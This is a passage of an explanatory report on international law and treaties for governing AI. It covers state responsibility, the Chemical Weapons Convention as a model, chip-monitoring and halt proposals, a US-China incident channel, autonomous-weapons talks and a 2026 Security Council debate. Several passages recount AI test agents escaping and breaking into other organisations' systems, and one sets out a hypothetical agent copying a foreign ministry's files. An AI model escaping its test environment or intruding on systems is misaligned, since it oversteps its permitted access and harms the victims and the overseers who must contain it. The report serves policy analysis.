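The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and will take effect three months or more after that. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, and because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

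### When a test agent enters a foreign government's system

Suppose a private developer in country A tests an unreleased agent. A network fault lets the agent reach the internet, where it breaks into a statistics portal run by country B's health ministry and copies files. The developer finds out but waits several weeks before telling B, much as OpenAI did with Australia.

The agent has no legal duties, so B has to look to the people and institutions behind it. The developer is subject to national law. B's prosecutors could investigate a hacking offence, but such offences usually require intent to gain unauthorised access, which nobody had. A negligence lawsuit is more promising, especially over the delay.

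Whether A is also responsible depends on its part in the events.

| What happened | Is country A responsible? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer acted alone and A could not have foreseen an escape | No | Private conduct |
| A knew that such tests were escaping and took no reasonable steps | Probably, if due diligence applies online | A's own failure |
| A government institute ran the test | Yes | State organ |
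| A's intelligence service ordered the break-in | Yes | Instructions |
| A's government took over the files and declared the operation its own | Yes | Later adoption |

In each of the last three cases, the break-in must also have breached a duty that A owed to B. That is uncertain when an agent only copies data, because states disagree about whether such an intrusion violates sovereignty. A break-in that shut down hospitals would be a much clearer breach.

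The 2026 accident at the UK's AI Security Institute showed that the case of the government institute is a real possibility. The institute's conduct is attributable to the United Kingdom in a way that OpenAI's is not attributable to the United States, even if their agents did the same thing. Governments that test dangerous models themselves therefore take on a legal risk that they would avoid by leaving the testing to companies.

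If the test was private, the outcome depends on what A knew. The developer's knowledge does not count as A's, because the developer is not part of the state. If A requires companies to report escapes, it will learn of them sooner and will then have to act. Refusing to collect such obvious information to avoid that duty would make it harder for A to show that it took reasonable care.

#### What the victim can demand

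If A is responsible, B can demand that A stop the breach and, where circumstances require it, guarantee that it won't happen again. A must also make full reparation, which might include having the copied files deleted, paying for B's investigation and repairs, and apologising. Compensation could be lower if B's ministry had negligently left the portal open. If a third country was also responsible, for example because it knowingly let the agent keep running on a server there, B could claim against both but could not recover more than its loss in total. Because the portal belongs to B itself, B would not have to go through A's courts first, as is often required when a state takes up a private citizen's claim.

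If A refuses, B may take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending one of its own obligations towards A, perhaps under a trade agreement. The International Law Commission requires B to first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, cannot involve force, and must be aimed at A, since the developer has broken no international rule.

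B should be careful about entering the developer's computers to collect evidence. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to obtain proof, and the ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. B would have a better excuse if the agent were still running and threatened its hospitals. A state may plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. B could make this plea even if A had done nothing wrong.

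If A is not responsible, B can still ban the developer's products, cancel its contracts and sue, but none of these steps ensures that the victims receive any money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a global system of accountability and compensation for AI harms that cross borders, but stresses that rivalry between states hinders the cooperation such a system would need.

A state with a strong claim may also have no court to take it to. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over the contras, and China has not given any. B would probably have to negotiate a settlement, and could expect a better offer if it buys a great deal from A's AI companies.

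## Proposed treaties and agreements between states

A country harmed by a foreign company's AI has mostly general rules to rely on, and often no court that can hear its case. A treaty could set more specific duties, such as a limit on training or a deadline for warning other countries. Because companies own most of the laboratories and computers, each state in the treaty would have to bind its companies by law and convince other states that the law worked. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done this with the large private chemical industry since 1997.

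### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. Many ingredients of these weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. This definition also covers chemicals invented after the convention was written.

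The promise applies to private actors through national law. Each member must make the forbidden acts crimes for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad, and must name an office to deal with the treaty's inspectors and with other members. Prosecutors can apply such laws too broadly. In the United States, they charged a Pennsylvania woman with using a chemical weapon after she put toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant to cover such local crimes.

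Companies must declare what they make or use once they pass certain amounts, which are lower for more dangerous chemicals.

| Group | Example | A site must declare | Routine inspections can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | More than 100 grams a year, with government approval | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne a year | Sites above 10 tonnes |
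| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | More than 30 tonnes a year | Sites above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | More than 200 tonnes a year | Sites above 200 tonnes |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) usually give a commercial plant two to five days' notice, compare its equipment and records with its declaration, and may take samples to look for undeclared weapons chemicals. Before the COVID-19 pandemic they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

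Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, private or public, in another member country at very short notice. The site's managers may protect their secrets by covering equipment, putting away papers and logging off computers, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came with. No member has asked for a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, probably because an unfounded accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return.

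The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules give governments a reason to join, since members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it. Chemical companies in those countries lose suppliers and customers, and will probably complain to their governments.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. The convention has worked less well against a government determined to cheat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Syria used chemical weapons after joining and did not comply with inspections, and how other members responded by suspending some of its rights.

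Treaty inspectors are unlikely to find private groups that hide their work. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. It had bought the ingredients through front companies and built its own factory. A group like this would never declare its factory, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would have no reason to visit. Catching it would depend on the police and on suppliers who noticed a strange order. An AI treaty would probably work the same way, with inspectors checking companies that declare themselves and national police looking for groups that do not.

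#### Why computing is harder to inspect

Tonnes of a chemical are hard to move unnoticed and leave traces on the equipment. But a model's parameters fit on a few disks, so someone can copy them and delete the original, and no inspector can prove that no other copy exists.

A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions, and its use could change from one week to the next. To tell the difference, inspectors might need to examine software and records that contain a developer's most valuable secrets. Letting the company log off its computers, as is allowed in challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would prevent inspectors from making this check.

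Quantities also become a poor guide to danger. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard gas as it did in 1997, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a treaty required companies to declare training runs above 10^26 operations, then four years later, at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^24 operations and declare nothing. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, which could bring in many more companies each time. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have amended its lists of chemicals too, but slowly. After the 2018 poisonings with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, new entries did not take effect until June 2020.

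Frontier training is easier to detect than other uses of AI because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply of AI chips with that of nuclear goods. Each product that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield also calculates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

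Auditors might be able to check whether chips are in use without seeing the work on them, which would protect companies' secrets. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. However, the auditor has to know that the chip exists, and the method would not reveal a gang running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer.

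### Lessons from nuclear and biological treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, including privately owned ones, but cannot punish anyone. It reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council, so an AI agency designed the same way would have little power over the United States and China, which can both veto the Council's response.

Opposition groups and defectors have sometimes exposed secret state programmes. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had continued to develop biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. These cases are a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers under an AI treaty, because a secret training run would need many skilled employees, any of whom could report it.

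Governments have tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed method over concerns about proprietary information. AI developers could object on the same grounds, with at least as much reason. Michael O'Hanlon, in the Brookings collection, suggests partial substitutes for inspections in biology, such as screening people who want advanced DNA-making tools and tracking leading scientists' work. The AI equivalent would be to monitor a few thousand researchers as well as the chips, which would be more intrusive and easier to abuse than monitoring chips alone.

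A dispute over an unrelated issue can disrupt even a well-designed inspection system. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each country inspected the other's bases. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### New international bodies

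Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe four institutions that governments could create or build from existing ones.

| Body | Task | Precedent | How it would reach companies | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on about AI's risks and benefits | The UN's climate science panel | Indirectly, through governments that use its findings | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
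| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization | National laws based on its standards, and possibly audits | Persuading states to join, and keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Partnerships with developers | Spreading technology that people can misuse |
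| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, computing power and models together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Developers would lend it models | Access to models, and taking staff from developers |

The UN has already created a scientific panel that resembles the first of these bodies. A panel can give governments a shared account of the danger, but states make few commitments to it, and it has no rules to enforce. Of the four bodies, only the governance organisation would set rules that states might break.

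The other bodies could still make those rules more acceptable. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might accept monitoring in return for access to advanced AI. The IAEA and the OPCW make a similar offer by helping their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. Access to AI would attract countries without a frontier developer more than the United States or China, which already have the technology. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring between rival great powers to be very difficult, although they think those powers might share an interest in safety.

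### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would promise to regulate its developers to a common minimum standard. The organisation would audit the country's regulator, and the regulator would police the companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

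International aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national authorities, while each country licenses its own airlines. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of these standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years. This gave the airlines a commercial reason to want stricter supervision at home, and certification could do the same for AI companies.

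The trade ban would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airport can refuse a plane, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a clothing factory planned its production with a model from an uncertified country. Auditors might also certify a country for good laws that its officials rarely enforce. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could protect a developer from it by moving the work into a military programme. The scheme would face its most serious test if the United States or China failed an audit, since few countries could afford to stop buying from either.

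### An agency and a treaty on chips

Belfield's plan includes a stronger penalty for countries that are not certified. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and, in time, would have to show that the run was acceptably safe. They would also protect their models from theft, report how they used large data centres and submit to independent tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the agency's certification could not import the most advanced chips.

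Under the plan, government institutes would first test models and agree on safeguards. The agency would later monitor compliance and try inspecting data centres. For chips, exporters would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number. Records of every change of owner and random audits would follow, and manufacturers would eventually build security features into the chips. The registry would be useful even without the later steps, because police cannot trace a smuggled chip that was never recorded.

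Belfield also considers a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at a few secure sites. Fewer private companies would then decide separately what to train and release. But a joint project that excluded China could easily look like an attempt to win the AI race, and Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last in the sequence.

The whole plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

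Political changes have also made the proposal harder to carry out. Belfield counted American reporting rules among the first steps, but Trump revoked the order they were based on in January 2025. The threat to withhold chips also becomes weaker as China makes its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy with a licence, although he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Other countries that import chips might complain that the countries with the technology had written stricter rules for everyone else, as many non-nuclear states have complained about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

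### An agreement to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to stop frontier AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues wrote it for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Members would promise to prevent anyone on their territory from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, and to monitor smaller runs above 10^22. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People could keep using existing models that members considered safe.

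The draft would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to move it to a monitored site. This rule would cover many universities and small firms as well as the leading developers. Member countries would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track chips and check what they were being used for, and members would use whistleblowers, interviews and their intelligence services to look for forbidden research. Penalties for a country that refused to comply could rise from sanctions to military force.

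The low limit leaves some room for algorithms to improve before a small, hidden cluster becomes dangerous. It would also require the companies and governments that have invested most in AI to give up more than they would under any other proposal here. The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop new ideas on paper, and democracies would have to decide how far to restrict scientists' speech. Threatening force against a nuclear power could itself lead to a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

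The draft is relevant even to people who oppose a halt, because a coordinated pause of a few months would need many of the same checks.

### Proposals for the United States and China

Kyle Chan's proposals in the Brookings collection would require much less of the two governments. The governments could first agree on safety guidelines for models, including restrictions on answers that would help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Each would then have to require or persuade its own developers to follow them. Either country could check compliance fairly easily by putting dangerous questions to the other's public models. The guidelines would be much less effective for open-weight models, because users can remove the restrictions.

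Chan's second idea is to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as examples of their prompts, patterns in their behaviour and their likely aims. Companies hold most of this information and would have to give it to their governments first. Two governments that both fear terrorists might exchange it willingly. A government that suspected the other of involvement would be more reluctant, because a warning could tell the attackers how investigators had found them. Anthropic, for example, attributed a 2025 hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

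The third proposal is an emergency hotline that officials could use to discuss the evidence about a disguised attack before anyone retaliated. A hotline needs no inspectors, but it works only if each government is willing to believe what the others tell it.

Qi Haotian supports all three ideas and advises the governments to begin with small exchanges on specific dangers, so that officials learn to work together before attempting anything ambitious. Qi also wants safety rules to allow poorer countries to develop. O'Hanlon doubts that such measures can stop malicious groups while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other.

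#### Why two countries are not enough

Zheng Lefeng objects that AI spreads too easily for two governments to contain. For example, even if American and Chinese developers all refused to help with a cyberattack, a malicious group could still run a downloaded model on a server in a third country.

Zheng treats cooperation between the United States and China as a starting point. The two countries would agree on "red lines" for the most dangerous uses, promote these in regional and global forums, and ask the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance to take up the threat from non-state actors. The UN could also clarify what states must do to prevent misuse. Zheng cites as a precedent the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls that agreement largely symbolic, and neither country gave up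 anything by making it.

Zheng is right about the use of AI, since the two countries would need much wider help to stop people from misusing models that already exist. But they could slow the creation of more dangerous models by themselves, because they host most of the leading laboratories and the largest computing clusters.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September 2026, and early accounts differed over what they had achieved on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, write that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement, although before the meeting American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying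 there were "no specific new AI developments". On this account, the two sides agreed only to continue a dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other.

The governments went further in their written statements. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both said they had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits by the end of November. The Associated Press adds in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, that they planned a separate memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

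These accounts are compatible if the result was a promise to build a channel rather than a finished system or a set of rules. The statements still differ on the channel's purpose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text still said "AI". The wording would matter if officials later disagreed about whether an accident with a modestly capable model was serious enough to report.

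#### Progress since September

On 10 November, Bessent said the new dialogue would include the direct channel and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list testing as a subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compared the two accounts on 17 November and found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the countries should report, or how either should respond to a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack.

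After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the promise from the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major military actions". Using a small drone that picks its own target could break the first version without breaking the second. The Chinese statement was more general and pledged further cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

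Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two leaders are due to meet again at a G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials may find it hard to discuss accidents frankly while their governments argue over chips, although Bessent insists that competition will not affect the agreement on military decisions.

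The channel can work only as fast as companies report to their governments. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until more than a week after the intrusion began, so American officials could not have warned anyone before then. Beijing would likewise depend on Chinese developers. Each government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Both governments could make the channel more reliable by requiring companies to report escapes within hours and by holding regular exercises. It would still connect only two countries, so a victim such as Australia would need its own arrangement.

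### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons only under human supervision and with limits on their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and the scale of force. In November 2026, *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) urged states to act immediately.

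#### Private makers and armed groups

A treaty of this kind would bind private manufacturers through their governments. A state could make it a crime to produce a banned weapon, refuse export licences, and demand test results before its army bought a permitted one. To comply, a company that makes drones to attack radar stations might have to build in a boundary that the drone cannot cross, a time limit on its search, and a way for a person to call off the attack. A company that makes cameras or delivery drones for civilians would probably have no duties under the treaty, even though an armed group could turn its products into weapons.

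Armed groups cannot join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but a 2001 amendment extends it to civil wars in countries that have accepted the change, and it binds every side, including rebels. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also forbids members from giving these weapons to any state or "non-State entity", which would be a useful model for autonomous weapons. Few armed groups worry about breaching a treaty they had no part in writing, so a ban on supplying them would probably restrain them more. Some do want to appear legitimate, and dozens have signed pledges against landmines with Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation.

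The CCW has no inspectorate, and autonomous weapons would be difficult to inspect because a software update could allow a drone that previously needed a person's approval to attack on its own. If the treaty required makers to store records of how a weapon chose its target, investigators could examine them, but an armed group could switch the recording off.

#### The November 2026 review conference

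Support for a treaty was broad before the CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly on 29 October. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the campaign for binding rules, and Jurist cites a count of 98 states that supported negotiating them or were open to it.

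The CCW decides by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Magnus Løvold criticises the outcome and describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

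Russia maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". It gives government experts two years to write a draft, which may be harder to reject than a proposal to write one. But Russia and the United States can each prevent the draft from becoming binding, so the mandate changes little unless one of them changes its position.

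Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the countries that object. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and most countries joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. Such a treaty could deprive manufacturers of markets and make the weapons less acceptable. It would be weakest where members felt threatened by a country outside it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

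### Competing positions on global rules

The United States opposes a global regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Mills reports that a year later, after the summer's accidents, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation and pointed to the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump's government has nevertheless accepted the incident channel and the promise on military decisions, so it seems willing to make narrow agreements that leave American companies free to develop AI.

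China publicly favours global rules. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control. But China also strongly emphasises national sovereignty and every country's right to develop, which would be hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. General commitments can also leave out a lot. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off, and very few real weapons would fit it.

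Britain is trying to bring the United States and China, both members of the G20, into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

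Those subjects fit the accidents of 2026 well, but the proposal does not yet specify who would do the checks or what would happen to a country that ignored them. G20 declarations are not legally binding and need every member's agreement, so the text could weaken as the Geneva text did. Companies would have to follow the compact only where national law required it. Britain may not have such a law by then, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's December report.

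Incident disclosure looks like the most promising part, since the United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves. A compact could give every member a named contact, a common definition of a serious incident and a deadline for warning foreign victims. This would extend the channel between the two countries to 19 more members and would not require inspectors. The compact could still fail if developers hid accidents from their governments, so each country would need a law requiring developers to report them.

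## Companies, scientists and campaigners in international negotiations

Only governments can sign a treaty or vote at the United Nations, but they often need outsiders' knowledge to write rules that work. While states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, chemical companies opened plants for trial inspections, which helped officials learn what inspectors could check without exposing trade secrets. Governments depend even more on AI developers, because officials may never have seen the most capable models. Scientists and campaigners also take part, so governments do not have to rely mainly on the companies that create the danger for information about it.

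### How outsiders take part

| Activity | Example | What outsiders gain | What only governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts | A developer explains how its agents escaped | A say in how officials define the problem | Force companies to reveal what they would rather hide |
| Drafting standards | Engineers agree on a way to test models | Rules that suit their own products | Make the standard compulsory |
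| Hosting unofficial talks | Two research institutes invite former officials | Contacts in both governments | Commit a country to an idea |
| Lobbying | A company asks ministers to soften a bill | Cheaper rules, or rules that burden rivals | Pass the law |
| Campaigning | Charities call for a ban on a weapon | Public attention and allies among smaller states | Negotiate and ratify the treaty |
| Watching compliance | Researchers record who breaks a treaty | Influence over states that value their reputation | Enter closed sites and impose penalties |

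Companies influence wording most directly when they help draft standards. Employers pay for the time of the engineers who do the drafting, so large firms can send more people than charities or small countries can. Under the EU's AI Act, a company is presumed to comply if it follows an officially recognised European standard. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of the members of the committee writing these standards worked for companies or consultancies. This majority lets companies fill in details that legislators left open, though it does not prove that the standards are weak.

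Outsiders can also monitor compliance with a treaty after states sign it. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate, so its members rely heavily on the *Landmine Monitor*, in which campaigners and researchers have recorded since 1999 who makes, lays and clears mines. The researchers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI did similar work for AI, using evidence that the agents had left in public. They could not have traced it if the accident had stayed on the company's own machines.

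### Who gets a hearing

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, suggests asking what interests non-state actors have, whether international bodies give them access, which of them participate, and how much influence they have. It sets out a research plan and leaves most of the answers to later work.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), by Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith, examines what different groups wanted from regulation, using responses to the European Commission's public consultations. Every type of group had concerns about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses worried less than other groups and wanted looser rules, particularly in countries with strong AI industries. The responses show only what groups were willing to say in public, so businesses may want even looser rules than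 they said.

Governments decide which non-state actors have access to international negotiations, and they sometimes use this power against one another. In 2022 Russia kept more than two dozen organisations out of UN talks on cybersecurity, and Ukraine objected to several Russian ones.

To take part in negotiations, an organization also needs someone to send. For part of its 2025 report on civilian AI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) drew on discussions with people in the industry, including smaller firms that felt poorly equipped to deal with harmful uses. These discussions reached companies that seldom appear at the UN, although people who accept such an invitation are probably more concerned than their competitors. If governments consult only the largest developers, they may write rules that require specialists most AI firms do not employ.

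Influence is the hardest of the four to measure, because a government may have its own reasons for doing what a company wants. A government may also refuse, as the United States did when its leading AI companies addressed the Security Council in September 2026.

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a Security Council meeting on AI that France called while it held the Council's presidency. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes hazardous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The paper also reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, whereas only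 five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

The Council had discussed AI before, but Stanciuc notes that this was the first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, lists formal meetings that Britain called in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024. South Korea organised another in September 2025.

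Company figures had spoken to the UN Security Council before 2026, including Anthropic's Jack Clark in 2023 and Meta's Yann LeCun in 2024. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the expected speakers in 2025 were the UN secretary-general and two scientists. In 2026, three of the four were chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that year, including Hugging Face's.

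#### What the four speakers asked for

Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first and asked for the most. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* names three threats, which are catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Bengio wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it, and wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. Bengio said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour, while acknowledging that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt.

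Altman largely agreed with Bengio about the danger. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman considered no level of catastrophic risk acceptable, whether the estimate was 10% or 0.1%. He asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share warnings. He said the standards should not protect established companies from new competitors.

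According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei, who spoke by video, asked countries to start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked them to build ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Finally, he asked them to adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying each other of incidents that matter to global security.

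Delangue, also speaking remotely, suggested requiring developers to share the full record of what an agent did in an incident. According to Xinhua, he thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers outmatch defenders and a few companies or countries hold an advantage over all the others. He proposed wider use of open-source tools as a remedy and objected to science-fiction imagery that frightens the public.

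All four supported better reporting or disclosure of incidents. Because they disagree about much else, this is good evidence that the idea is practical. Their other requests fit their own positions more closely. Hugging Face makes its money from openly shared models, and Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe-by-design AI. Xinhua's summary does not list licences or compulsory insurance among the executives' requests. Common standards would cost OpenAI and Anthropic less, because both already run most of the tests they would probably require.

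#### How states answered

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies, which he said were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He also promised to seek a single set of global standards during Britain's G20 presidency, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI.

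The United States refused, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) says China also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Open-source cooperation would suit China's developers, who make the best open-weight models. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council should organise collective defences before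 a collapse, but warned against both too much and too little regulation.

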